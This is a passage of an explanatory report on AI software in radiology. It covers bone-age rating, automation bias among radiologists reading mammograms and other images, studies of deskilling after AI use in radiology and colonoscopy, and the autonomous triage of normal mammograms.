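The endocrinologist could open the image herself. Mameli and colleagues advise endocrinologists to do so instead of relying on the report, because radiologists' bone-age reports vary. They also want the images to be available at all times, since automatic software and inexperienced radiologists may both miss mild deformities. This advice comes from the paper's discussion, and the panel did not vote on it. Endocrinologists who follow it may catch some of the missed findings, but we can't tell how many from the estimate above.

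The evidence on human error is a good reason to let software rate the hand, but it has little bearing on whether someone should also look for disease.

### Why the licence excludes asylum seekers

BoneXpert's licence prohibits using the program to assess the age of asylum seekers. Thodberg and colleagues add that the European Society of Paediatric Radiology does not endorse using bone age to establish an undocumented age. Radiopaedia's *bone age radiograph* lists immigration cases and elite sport among the non-clinical uses, but notes that experts do not recommend assessing age from X-rays alone.

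In a clinic, the doctor knows the child's age and wants to know how mature the bones are. An immigration authority would have to estimate age from the bones, and healthy children of the same age differ too much in bone maturity for that. If 17-year-old boys have an average bone age of 17 with a standard deviation of one year, about one in six will have a bone age of 18 or more. An official who took a bone age of 18 as proof of adulthood would class those boys as adults. A radiologist who checked the image could not correct the mistake, because the bone age would be right.

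## When a radiologist checks the AI output, are its errors caught?

Radiologists catch only some of the AI's errors. In experiments, readers who can see an AI result accept a good share of its errors, including errors they avoid when they read alone. Most of this evidence comes from mammography. Nobody seems to have published a direct test of whether radiologists follow badly wrong AI bone-age ratings.

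Automation bias takes two forms. In an error of commission, the reader acts on the software's wrong output, for example by signing a wrong bone age or by recalling a healthy woman because the program marked a harmless spot on her mammogram. In an error of omission, the reader overlooks something the software did not mark.

A checker can also make the opposite error, rejecting useful information because an algorithm supplied it. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a 2024 statement by five radiology societies, calls this algorithmic aversion.

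### Cancers that the software missed

In *Automation bias in action* (2026), Taib, Partridge and colleagues, led by Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham, measured errors of omission in ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience. They assessed 60 mammograms without AI while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later, they assessed the same 60 with Lunit, a commercial program that marks suspicious regions and scores each from 0 to 100. It displayed every mark that scored 10 or more.

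The researchers chose many cases that the program got wrong. It had marked 26 of the cancers and missed 14. Of the 20 women without cancer, 14 had false marks on their images and six had none.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median sensitivity, cancers that the AI missed | 71% | 39% |
| Median specificity, healthy women with false AI marks | 21% | 39% |
| Fixations per second, cancers that the AI missed | 0.47 | 0.44 |
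| Length of a fixation, healthy women with false AI marks | 0.56 seconds | 0.54 seconds |

A fixation is a moment when the eyes rest on one spot. The first row means that of 10 cancers the program misses, an unaided reader would find about 7 and an aided reader about 4. In about 3 of those 10 women, the aided reader would miss a cancer that the same reader would have found without the program.

Sensitivity probably fell for all ten readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a P-value of 0.002 for the fall. This is the lowest value the study's statistical test can produce with ten readers, and it occurs only when all ten change in the same direction.

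Surprisingly, readers cleared more healthy women after seeing the program's false marks. The typical reader cleared only three of the 14 healthy women in the second row without AI, so people also found these mammograms hard to judge, but cleared five or six with the false marks on the screen. The marks' low scores may have reassured readers who were already suspicious. On one healthy woman's mammogram, the program's three marks scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers had marked something for recall when reading alone, and only two did so with the program.

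Both results fit with readers recalling fewer women in the second round, when they had AI. But because everyone read without AI first, the software may not have caused the change. Readers may have become less inclined to recall women when they went through the set again, which would have lowered sensitivity and raised specificity even without AI. Starting half of the readers with AI would have separated the two explanations.

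The eye tracking gives some support to automation bias. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, reports that the readers' gaze changed only on cases where the AI was wrong. A general change of habit should have affected the other cases too. But the changes were tiny, with fixations becoming 6 per cent less frequent while sensitivity fell by nearly half. An average over a whole mammogram could hide a larger change at the tumour itself, or the readers may have looked at the tumour and dismissed it. The published accounts also disagree about the shorter fixations. The team's abstract and Hall link them to false marks, while AuntMinnie links them to missed cancers.

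The study is good evidence that experienced readers can miss cancers in this way, but the size of the fall is a poor guide to how often they do so in ordinary screening. Two-thirds of the women in the test set had cancer, compared with about one in 200 in a screening programme, and the software missed 14 of 40 cancers because the researchers had deliberately included cases it got wrong. They also acknowledge that they tested one company's software on readers with little experience of using AI.

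### How a flawed assistant can still help

A reader may lose some of the cancers that the software misses and still find more cancers overall, because the software also points out cancers that she would have overlooked. Let m be the share of cancers that the software misses. If the reader's sensitivity on those falls by 32 percentage points, her sensitivity on the marked cancers has to rise by this much to break even:

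gain needed = 32 × m ÷ (1 − m)

If the software misses 10 per cent of cancers, the reader's detection rate for marked cancers must rise by 3.6 percentage points to offset her losses among the unmarked ones. Out of 100 cancers, she loses about three of the ten unmarked ones, so she has to find about three more among the 90 marked ones. She needs a gain of 8 points if the software misses 20 per cent, and 17 points if it misses 35 per cent, as it did in the Nottingham test set.

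Results from real screening suggest that the gains from AI support can outweigh the losses. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) describes the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two people. AI-supported reading detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading. Sensitivity was 80.5 per cent with AI support and 73.8 per cent without it, and specificity was 98.5 per cent in both groups. The trial shows that the gains outweighed any losses, but readers in the AI group may still have missed some cancers that the AI had not marked and that they would have found alone.

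### Who follows wrong advice?

The experiment that made automation bias a prominent concern in radiology came three years before the Nottingham study. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists saw a suggested category that supposedly came from AI. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* gives the share of mammograms they rated correctly:

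| Experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made a large difference when the suggestion was wrong but almost none when it was correct. Even the most experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. The table doesn't show how the radiologists would have rated those mammograms without a suggestion, so each group's lower accuracy on them could be partly because they were harder to read.

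Experience protected readers more in a 2025 study of false alarms on brain MRI, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in the wall of an artery. When software wrongly marked something harmless as an aneurysm, the number of readings called unremarkable fell from 19 of 30 to 7 of 30 among inexperienced readers and from 18 to 14 among moderately experienced readers. It stayed at 19 among very experienced readers.

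Experts therefore seem better at rejecting a false mark than at noticing a missing one. This makes sense, because an expert can look at a marked spot and judge it for herself, but she has no reason to look anywhere in particular when a mark is missing.

Eye tracking in a more favourable study fits this explanation. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025) found that radiologists with AI looked longer at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast. The twelve radiologists read 150 mammograms, and Hall (2025) reports that they scored 4 per cent higher on a combined measure of accuracy with AI, with no difference in reading time. Gommers and colleagues describe the search as more efficient. That holds when the cancer lies in an area the software has marked, but radiologists who search this way pay less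 attention to a cancer elsewhere.

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (2024) found a pattern similar to the one in Nottingham. With AI support, sensitivity fell by 7 per cent, specificity rose by 28 per cent and the average reading time for two readers dropped from 21 to 13 seconds. This test set also contained far more cancers than ordinary screening would.

Not every study finds deference. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) compared second readers who followed an AI first reader with those who followed a human one. When the first reading was wrong, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the correct final decision if the mistake was the AI's. People may be more willing to contradict a program than a colleague. Final accuracy was still lower with an AI first reader, at 80.8 per cent compared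 with 85.0 per cent with a human, because the AI raised more false alarms at the chosen threshold than human first readers did.

### Does an unaided first reading protect the radiologist?

In an AI second read, the radiologist has searched the whole image before the software can draw her attention to one part of it. She also has an opinion of her own to compare with the result. Automation bias should therefore do less damage than in AI-assisted reading, and many specialists recommend this order. Filippo Pesapane, a breast radiologist at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan, calls it "the cheapest available protection" in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*

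His own experiment found that giving an opinion before seeing the AI's recommendation protected radiologists very little. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, first without AI and later with it. The team secretly moved 30 per cent of the AI's recommendations by one category on a scale like BI-RADS. In half of the altered cases, the radiologists saw the AI's recommendation before deciding, and they followed the wrong advice in 65 of 180 readings (36.1 per cent). In the other half, they gave their opinion first, then saw the recommendation and could change their minds. They gave up a correct opinion in 61 of 180 readings (33.9 per cent).

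These percentages measure slightly different things. The 36.1 per cent probably overstates the AI's influence, because neighbouring categories are easy to confuse and a radiologist who saw the AI first might have chosen the wrong one anyway. The 33.9 per cent includes only opinions that changed after the radiologist saw the AI. On these figures, reading the image unaided first may have given no protection against the AI's errors.

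The order of reading may still matter. The experiment tested a difference of one category, which a radiologist can concede without feeling that she has made a serious mistake. A bone age that differs from her own by eighteen months is harder to concede. The experiment also tested how radiologists classify a finding, while the Nottingham study tested whether they find it. If the software missed a tumour that a radiologist had already marked, she would have to delete her mark to agree with it. No study described here tests that directly, but reading first should help most in that situation.

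The order is also hard to enforce. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a study of German screening, radiologists could see from the work list, before opening a mammogram, whether the AI had tagged it as normal. Some read all the "normal" ones in the AI viewer and then switched to other software for the rest. A reader who has seen the tag can't give an unaided first opinion, even if she opens the image without marks.

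### Bone-age ratings

Chang, Chou and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence algorithm improves radiologists’ bone age assessment accuracy* (2025), set out to measure automation bias in bone age assessment. Six radiologists in Taiwan estimated the bone age of 200 hands with and without their hospital's own program, and recorded whether they agreed with its estimates. With the program, their average error fell from 0.74 years to 0.46. Their estimates became at least a year more accurate in 16.8 per cent of cases and at least a year less accurate in 2.3 per cent.

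The two junior radiologists rejected 45 of the program's 400 ratings, and the two senior ones rejected 130. Chang and colleagues conclude that less experienced radiologists are more prone to automation bias. But accepting a rating shows bias only if there was reason to doubt it, and this program's average error was 0.26 years. The junior radiologist who rejected the fewest ratings, 18 of 200, had the lowest average error of all six, 0.30 years. All six had larger average errors with the program than the program had alone.

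The study therefore provides more evidence that the radiologists trusted the program too little than that they trusted it too much. The reference ratings also favor the program, because the two experts who set them had rated the local images used to train it. The program was usually within three months of the reference, so it made few large errors for the radiologists to follow.

A Chinese study suggests that doctors would follow many of them. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Bone Age Assessment to Improve the Accuracy and Consistency*, compared doctors at three levels of experience with a program whose average error was 0.332 years:

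| | Average error alone | Average error with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Senior | 0.403 years | 0.325 years |
| Mid-level | 0.469 years | 0.344 years |
| Junior | 0.755 years | 0.370 years |

With AI, all three groups' average errors were within two weeks of the program's. The two endocrinologists in Guangzhou also matched their program almost exactly. Such similar averages would be an odd coincidence if the doctors were judging every hand afresh, though they don't prove that the doctors copied each rating. Agreeing this closely with the program makes the bone age more accurate for most children, but it also means that the doctor's review may change little in the rare case where the program badly misreads a hand.

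Radiologists who contribute their own judgement can do better than the program. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted interpretation of bone age radiographs improves accuracy and decreases variability*, Tajmir, Lee and colleagues (2019) found an RMSE of 0.661 years for radiologists alone, 0.601 for the program alone and 0.508 for radiologists using the program. If human and software errors are independent, averaging the two ratings would give

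½ × √(0.661² + 0.601²) ≈ 0.45 years

Averaging the radiologist's number with the program's works only if she settles on hers before she sees its number. This is a reason to use AI as a second reader in difficult cases, although doing so saves no reading time.

Chang's hospital has since registered a trial that should give a more direct answer. It aims to measure automation bias among radiologists of different seniority (MedPath, *Artificial Intelligence Assisted Bone Age Assessment*, 2025). Six radiologists will rate 200 hands with either real or fake AI ratings, without knowing that some are fake (registry copy on Syfrah, 2025). The main data collection was due to end in February 2026, but no results seem to have appeared.

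The trial's fake ratings are real ratings in random order, so many will be obviously wrong for the hand shown and easy to reject. The trial could therefore overstate how well radiologists catch the software's errors, because they might still accept more plausible ones.

### What this means for each way of working

AI-assisted reading is the most prone to automation bias, because the radiologist sees the software's rating before forming her own. In an AI second read, she rates the image first, so a department that records that rating can at least measure how often radiologists change a correct rating after seeing the software's.

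In AI rating with image check, the radiologist doesn't check the number closely, so she makes little judgement of her own that the software could bias. Her agreement with the program is therefore almost no evidence about its accuracy, and the same is true of the low override rates that Thodberg and colleagues found.

Mammography software looks for the same cancers as the radiologist, so she can mistake an unmarked image for a second opinion that no cancer is present. A bone-age program doesn't look for disease, and a radiologist who remembers this has no reason to search less carefully herself. Its neatly annotated image could still reassure her, though nobody appears to have tested this. Opening the original radiograph before the annotated copy would take no extra effort.

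In exception-only reading, a radiologist sees only the images that the program has rejected. The program gives no bone age for these images, so its output can't influence her reading.

When the referrer acts on AI output, an endocrinologist who opens the radiograph has usually already seen the AI result. She is then as open to its influence as a radiologist doing AI-assisted reading. Her knowledge of the child may help her question a wrong result, but it may also help her find a reason to accept it.

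### Remedies

According to AuntMinnie, Taib and colleagues advise vendors to choose algorithms and thresholds that miss fewer cancers, since readers may dismiss false marks. But they don't want the number of marks to rise, because the median reading time in Nottingham went from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 with four or more. Lowering the threshold of the same program would add marks, so missing fewer cancers without adding marks probably takes a more accurate program. Less experienced readers in the aneurysm study did not dismiss false marks, so extra ones could also harm their patients. The team tested only one threshold, so the benefit of changing it is unknown.

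According to RSNA, Dratsch proposes showing the probability behind each result, teaching users how the system reasons and making them feel accountable for their own decisions. Showing a score is not enough, since the Nottingham readers had one and still missed cancers. It also cannot help with a tumour the software has not marked, because only marks get scores. Readers can also become more confident for the wrong reason. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), residents who changed only their confidence after seeing the AI's result mostly did so because they trusted that result more than their first judgement.

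Results conflict on whether explanations help radiologists catch the AI's errors. Pesapane's experiment tested heatmaps, which colour the parts of the image that most influenced the AI. They halved the rate at which radiologists followed wrong advice, to 17.8 per cent when the AI came first and 17.2 per cent when it came second. But the heatmaps always came in the last of three rounds, when the radiologists had already read every mammogram twice. The team also seems to have altered the AI's recommendations without altering the heatmaps, so a mismatch between the two could have revealed the error. If the AI were really mistaken, its heatmap would match its mistake.

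Other experiments found much less benefit. Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* describes one comparing local explanations, which point to part of the image, with global ones, which explain the system's reasoning more generally. When the advice was wrong, doctors were right in only 23.6 per cent of cases with local explanations and 26.1 per cent with global ones. Local explanations also made them trust the AI sooner, whether or not it was correct. In another experiment, systematically biased AI lowered clinicians' accuracy to 61.7 per cent, and adding explanations raised it only to 63.9 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance (AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*).

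Training has not solved the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, gave doctors with AI training either sound or partly wrong advice from a language model. Sánchez reports that the wrong advice still misled them. Because every participant had this training, the trial can't show whether it reduced the effect. The trial also tested diagnostic reasoning about written cases, which may differ from searching an image.

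In RSNA's press release on her study, Gommers suggests a more radical remedy, which is to hide the AI's output unless it is likely to help. For bone age, a department could have the radiologist rate a small random sample of hands before the program's numbers appear. Rating 20 hands a year at three minutes each would take an hour and give the radiologist some practice without the software.

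## Do radiologists lose skill when software does the reading?

Some studies suggest that doctors accustomed to AI find less when they work without it, but there is little evidence that the loss lasts. Three radiologists reported fewer lung nodules just after they stopped using AI, but three months later they reported more than ever. Polish endoscopists (doctors who examine the bowel with a camera) found fewer growths on days without AI, while a Norwegian trial found no such effect after the software was removed. Nobody appears to have tested whether radiologists who have used bone-age software for years can still estimate bone age from a hand X-ray as well as they did before.

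### Losing a skill, never learning it, and paying less attention

Deskilling is a decline in what people can do unaided after relying on automation. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology*, a 2026 survey of lung specialists, attributes it to reduced independent practice. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) describes a group of accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade and, when they had to manage without it, had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

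Trainees face a different problem, because they may never learn the skill. The same article describes a trial in which the AI company Anthropic gave 52 software engineers a basic coding task and prompted half of them to use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the assisted engineers averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. The assisted group did particularly badly on questions about finding errors in code, a skill they would need to check the assistant's work.

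A radiologist may also just pay less attention for a while. If she has grown used to marks on the image, she may search less carefully when there are none, although she could still find as much as before if she tried. Her unaided results would look as bad as if she had lost the skill, so a single test just after the software is switched off can't distinguish the two, but a second test some weeks later might.

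### Lung nodules before and after AI

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Shifts in Pulmonary Nodule Detection After Stopping AI Assistance*, compared how three senior general radiologists read the same scans before and after using AI. The radiologists had reported 980 chest CT scans before they had any AI for chest CT. For about 26 months, they then used software that finds lung nodules, small spots that are usually harmless but can be early cancer. After they stopped, each reread their own old scans without AI, and again after three months without the software.

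| Reading | Scans with at least one reported nodule, of 980 |
|---|---|
| Original reports, before AI | 370 (37.8%) |
| Reread just after stopping AI | 260 (26.5%) |
| Reread after three months without AI | 423 (43.2%) |

The original reports and the rereadings are hard to compare, which weakens the apparent finding that AI made the radiologists less attentive and a break restored them. The original reports were part of patients' care, and the radiologists could use information from the request and earlier scans. For the rereadings they had only the images, and no patient's treatment depended on the answer. Either difference could have lowered the number of nodules they reported, even if they had never used AI.

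The two rereadings are a fairer comparison because the radiologists did both in the same way. The number of scans with a reported nodule rose by 163 from the first to the second. But by then the radiologists were seeing the same scans for the second time in a few months. They may have remembered some of them, or searched harder because they knew they had given up the software for a study.

The final figure is also higher than the original one, which recovered attention alone would not explain. Something else must have raised it, perhaps familiarity with the scans or a greater willingness to mention tiny spots, and that could also explain part of the rise from 26.5 per cent.

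We also don't know which reading was the most accurate, because the study had no reference standard to establish which scans really contained nodules. Some of the extra findings in the last reading may have been false alarms, and in the middle reading the radiologists may have left out spots that they saw but thought unimportant. The readings differed mainly in nodules of 5 mm or less, which radiologists may leave out on purpose or by mistake.

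The study had no comparison group of radiologists who had never used AI and reread their own old scans twice, so it can't show how much of the change came from rereading. It also had only three readers. The results are a reason to be careful in the first weeks after software fails or a department withdraws it, but they are weak evidence that the radiologists had lost any skill, because any shortfall in the first rereading was gone three months later.

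### The colonoscopy study

The most widely reported evidence comes from outside radiology. In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A standard measure of quality is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) followed 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced polyp-detecting software in late 2021. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

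In the three months before the AI software arrived, the endoscopists found an adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4 per cent. In the three months afterwards, they had the software only on some days. On the days without it, they found an adenoma in 145 of 648 examinations, or 22.4 per cent.

This study was observational, although the centres were also taking part in a randomised trial that assigned patients to colonoscopy with or without AI according to the date. The two percentages come from different months, before and after the centres introduced the software, and patients were not randomised between those periods. Other changes between those months could therefore explain the fall.

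A change in the patients was one possible explanation for the drop. Those in the later period were slightly younger, which makes adenomas less likely, but more of them were men, who have more adenomas. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 per cent lower than in the earlier period. The adjustment could not account for every difference between the patients, because the reason for the colonoscopy was not recorded in 37 per cent of cases.

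Workload is a harder explanation to dismiss. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London points out that the number of colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may be more tired or have less time for each patient. The later count also leaves out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the software arrived, so the real increase was probably larger. Sánchez adds seasonal variation and longer-term trends as possible explanations. The study didn't track detection at centres without AI over the same winter for comparison.

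Budzyń's team told The Hospitalist that the fall in detection rates pointed to a real change in behaviour because it appeared in several centres and among most of the endoscopists, but a heavier workload could also have affected most of them. The team was surprised that the fall was larger in centres that had started with higher rates. Chance tends to produce this pattern, because a centre that has had an unusually good three months will usually do less well in the next three.

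If AI did cause the fall, reduced attention is a more plausible explanation than lost skill. The endoscopists had 27.6 years of experience on average, and three months is a short time in which to forget how to find adenomas. In an earlier experiment by Troya and colleagues, endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when they had AI, as if they were waiting for the software to mark something. Endoscopists could carry that habit over to days without AI.

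The endoscopists found almost the same number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, before and after (0.062 and 0.063 per colonoscopy). They may have missed mainly less dangerous growths. But advanced adenomas were so rare that the study could not rule out a rise or fall of nearly half.

The study prompted several letters, including one by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025). In their reply, Budzyń and two co-authors describe their study as hypothesis-generating, but they raise a problem for AI trials in general. Suppose doctors found adenomas in 28 per cent of patients before they had any AI, and now find them in 28 per cent with AI and 22 per cent without. A trial comparing the last two figures would show a gain of six percentage points from the software, although patients were no better off than before AI.

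### A trial that found no lasting loss

The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, so the study could not show what happens after doctors stop using it. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) tested this at three Norwegian clinics. Thirteen endoscopists did 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before AI, with it and after its removal. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies.

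| Colonoscopies with a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it, but neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start. The inexperienced group's apparent improvement, from 31.9 to 36.3 per cent, largely disappears when the analysis accounts for which doctors did the examinations. Three of the seven doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

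For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 7 per cent lower after using AI than before, with a plausible range from 24 per cent lower to 12 per cent higher. A lasting loss as large as the 31 per cent in Poland therefore looks unlikely. But the Norwegian trial did not count polyps under 5 mm, so it could not have detected the same effect if the Polish endoscopists missed mainly small ones. The software also made no difference to the experienced Norwegians while it was on, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill.

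Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the fall in the Polish study was temporary and would have disappeared after the endoscopists stopped using AI. That would also fit the lung-nodule study. They also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI held steady after the software was introduced, although growing experience over those three years could have hidden a loss of skill.

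### Residents who learn with AI

The best figures on AI in radiology training come from *Upskilling or deskilling?* (Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues, 2025), a study of eight residents in Brescia, Italy, four in their first year and four in their third. As in bone-age rating, the residents graded images on a scale. They scored lung damage in chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients by giving each of six lung regions 0 to 3 points, for a total of up to 18.

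Each of the eight residents scored 50 X-rays without AI, 50 with AI available at the click of a button, and 50 with the program's scores already on the screen. With the button, they asked for AI in 70 per cent of cases. Their errors were significantly smaller in both AI conditions. Agreement among them, on a scale where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.665 without AI to 0.788 with the button and 0.813 with the scores already on the screen. Easier images don't explain the gains, since experienced radiologists had made slightly larger errors on the two sets the residents read with AI.

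These gains help doctors in training, and in a busy hospital they benefit patients immediately. But they do not show that the residents learned anything, because nobody tested them afterwards without the program. Eight people who rely on the same suggestion will agree with one another more, even if none of them has become better at scoring. The engineers in Anthropic's trial had also completed a task with AI, and it was clear only from the quiz how much less they had learned.

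Savardi and colleagues examined what happened when the program was wrong. Five experienced radiologists had agreed that an error of up to 2 points in the total was acceptable. As the program's error rose from 2 to 3 points, the residents' errors rose with it. Beyond 3 points, the residents followed the program less closely, and their average error levelled off at 2.88 points with the button and 2.75 with the scores on display. Savardi and colleagues call this resilience, but the residents' average error on these images was still above the acceptable limit.

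Bone-age software could leave a wider gap in training. A resident who trains in a department where BoneXpert supplies every bone age may never open the atlas. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review for sonographers (the staff who carry out ultrasound scans), describes the same risk for trainees who measure only with AI. They may never gain the unaided skill needed to recognise a wrong measurement. According to the review, there is no direct evidence of deskilling in sonographers.

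### How much practice is left in bone age?

In a department that relies on the software for nearly everything, people rate only the hands that it refuses. With the refusal rates of 0.4 and 3 per cent given earlier, the median department would have this many a year:

300 × 0.004 = 1.2 hands

300 × 0.03 = 9 hands

If three radiologists share the work equally, each used to rate 100 hands a year and now rates at most three. At the lower refusal rate, each would rate one hand every two and a half years. The busiest department in the BoneXpert survey, with 3,500 images a year, would have between 14 and 105 refusals a year, and 105 would be enough to keep one person in practice. The smallest department, with 20 images a year, would average one refusal every 20 months to 12 years.

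How much practice radiologists keep depends heavily on the program. BoneView did not give an exact rating for a fifth of the Leipzig hands, which would leave a median department with about 60 hands a year to rate by eye. PANDA rated all of them, so its users would get no practice.

The hands that BoneXpert rejects are also among the hardest to rate. Some have deformed bones, and because the atlas shows healthy children, it may have no image that looks much like them. If the problem is a bad X-ray, the hospital can take another and run the program again, so the easier cases may never reach a human rater. In Johannesburg, repeat X-rays might have allowed BoneXpert to rate four of the six hands it rejected, leaving only those of the two children who could not straighten their fingers. A radiologist who has barely used the atlas for years would then have to return to it for cases on which even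 practised raters might disagree.

No one knows how much skill she would have lost by then. The lung and bowel studies are a poor guide because they tested whether doctors notice small, easily missed findings. A bone-age rater always has to give an answer, so the task depends less on attention and more on judgement. The atlas also supplies the reference images, so she does not have to remember what a seven-year-old's hand looks like. She would probably be slow and less consistent at first, then improve after reading a few dozen hand X-rays.

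The search for disease is closer to what the lung and bowel studies tested. In AI rating with image check, the most common arrangement, radiologists stop practising with the atlas but keep looking for abnormal bones. In exception-only reading, they stop doing both. They would still look for bone disease on other radiographs, but they would rarely see a healthy child's hand, which would make it harder to judge whether a short metacarpal is unusual.

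### Can a tedious skill be allowed to lapse?

Van de Sande and colleagues argue that losing practice is not harmful in itself. In what they call skill reallocation, clinicians do less of the work that a tool does reliably and turn their attention to something else, much as people did with calculators and pilots did with autopilot. Bone-age rating seems a good candidate because it is slow and repetitive, and in Tübingen the software made far fewer gross errors than the doctors who rated hands as part of their routine. A radiologist who no longer spends three minutes with the atlas can use one of those minutes to look at the bones.

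The letter attaches a condition, however. Hospitals must keep the human abilities that they need when automation is "absent, degraded, or misleading".

For bone age, losing the software temporarily is the least serious of these problems. The median department gets about six requests a week, so a week-long outage would make about six children wait a little longer for a result that is rarely urgent. An outage would be more serious for software that looks for bleeding in the brain.

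Misleading results are a better reason to keep the skill. An endocrinologist may call to say that a bone age doesn't fit the child. Someone then has to rate the hand from scratch, which a radiologist who never learned to use the atlas can't do. Any department that wants to test its software on its own patients also needs people who can rate the same images for comparison. If hospitals everywhere let the skill lapse, they would eventually have only other programs to check the software against.

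Neither task requires every radiologist to know how to rate hands. A few people who do it often would be more useful than many who do it once a year, and they could work for several hospitals. If ten median departments each refused seven hands a year and sent them to one reader, she would rate 70 a year. Endocrinologists who still read their own patients' radiographs could also fill this role.

### Proposed remedies

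Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to schedule periods of routine work or simulation with the AI turned off, and to track performance separately with and without it. In another letter, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov of Sheba Medical Center in Israel recommend regular AI-free sessions and formal tests of competence for trainees. Budzyń and his co-authors mention techniques that make doctors think a case through before they accept an AI's answer.

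None of the proposed remedies has good evidence behind it yet. "There is no established solution against deskilling right now," Mori says in the June 2026 article that Scientific American reprinted. The Polish study gives a reason to doubt the most popular suggestion, AI-free days. The endoscopists there still did 47 per cent of their colonoscopies without AI, far more than anyone is likely to schedule, and their detection rate fell anyway. If AI caused that fall, unaided practice alone did not prevent it. In the lung-nodule study, reporting rose after three months entirely without AI, but a department that wants to keep using the software can't stop using it for that long.

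AI-free practice may still work better for bone age, where the problem is more likely to be lack of practice than inattention. Feedback is also easy to provide, because a resident can write down her rating and then compare it with the program's, which is accurate enough to learn from for most hand X-rays. The residents in Brescia said they would prefer to see the AI's score after forming their own. To find out whether this helps residents learn, a hospital could have half of them rate each X-ray before seeing the program's number and the other half start from that number, then test both groups without the software on X-rays that an expert panel has rated.

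This would take little time. If three radiologists each spent an hour a year on the 20-hand sample suggested earlier, they would use about three of the roughly ten hours the department saves by leaving the rating to the software.

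## Which examinations are already acted on without a radiologist viewing them?

Doctors already act on some retinal photographs, tuberculosis X-rays and bone ages that no radiologist has seen. At least one clinic in Lithuania also lets software report normal chest X-rays by itself. Since September 2026, European breast screening programmes have been allowed to leave clearly normal mammograms to software, though the software's maker doesn't expect them to start immediately.

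With mammograms and chest X-rays, the software takes over a defined part of the radiologist's work. In diabetes, tuberculosis and emergency care, its output goes to another clinician, who orders a test or treats the patient.

### Clearly normal mammograms

According to the Berlin company Vara, screening programmes across Europe have two radiologists read every mammogram, although about 97 per cent are normal. In September 2026 Vara announced that it had a CE mark, which medical devices need for sale in the European Union, for what it calls autonomous triage. The software is allowed to report examinations it classifies as clearly normal without a radiologist, while at least one radiologist still reads each of the others (AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*). This is exception-only reading on the five levels of reliance.

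The certificate covers only organised screening of women without symptoms, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*. A woman who has found a lump still needs a radiologist. No programme has to adopt autonomous triage, and some national guidelines forbid it. Where a programme adopts it, a woman whose mammogram the software clears waits for her next invitation. If the software has missed a cancer, she will probably find out when she develops symptoms or at the next screening.

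No radiologist opens the mammograms that Vara's software clears. Vara compares this arrangement to an autopilot, although a pilot stays in the cockpit for the whole flight. Its monitoring system returns a site to full human reading if the site's results drift.

### What PRAIM tested

Vara's main evidence is PRAIM, the study of German screening published as *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. The Next Web correctly objects that PRAIM tested a different workflow, in which two radiologists still read every mammogram with support from the software. But the study also contains some useful evidence about the images that Vara now wants to leave unread.

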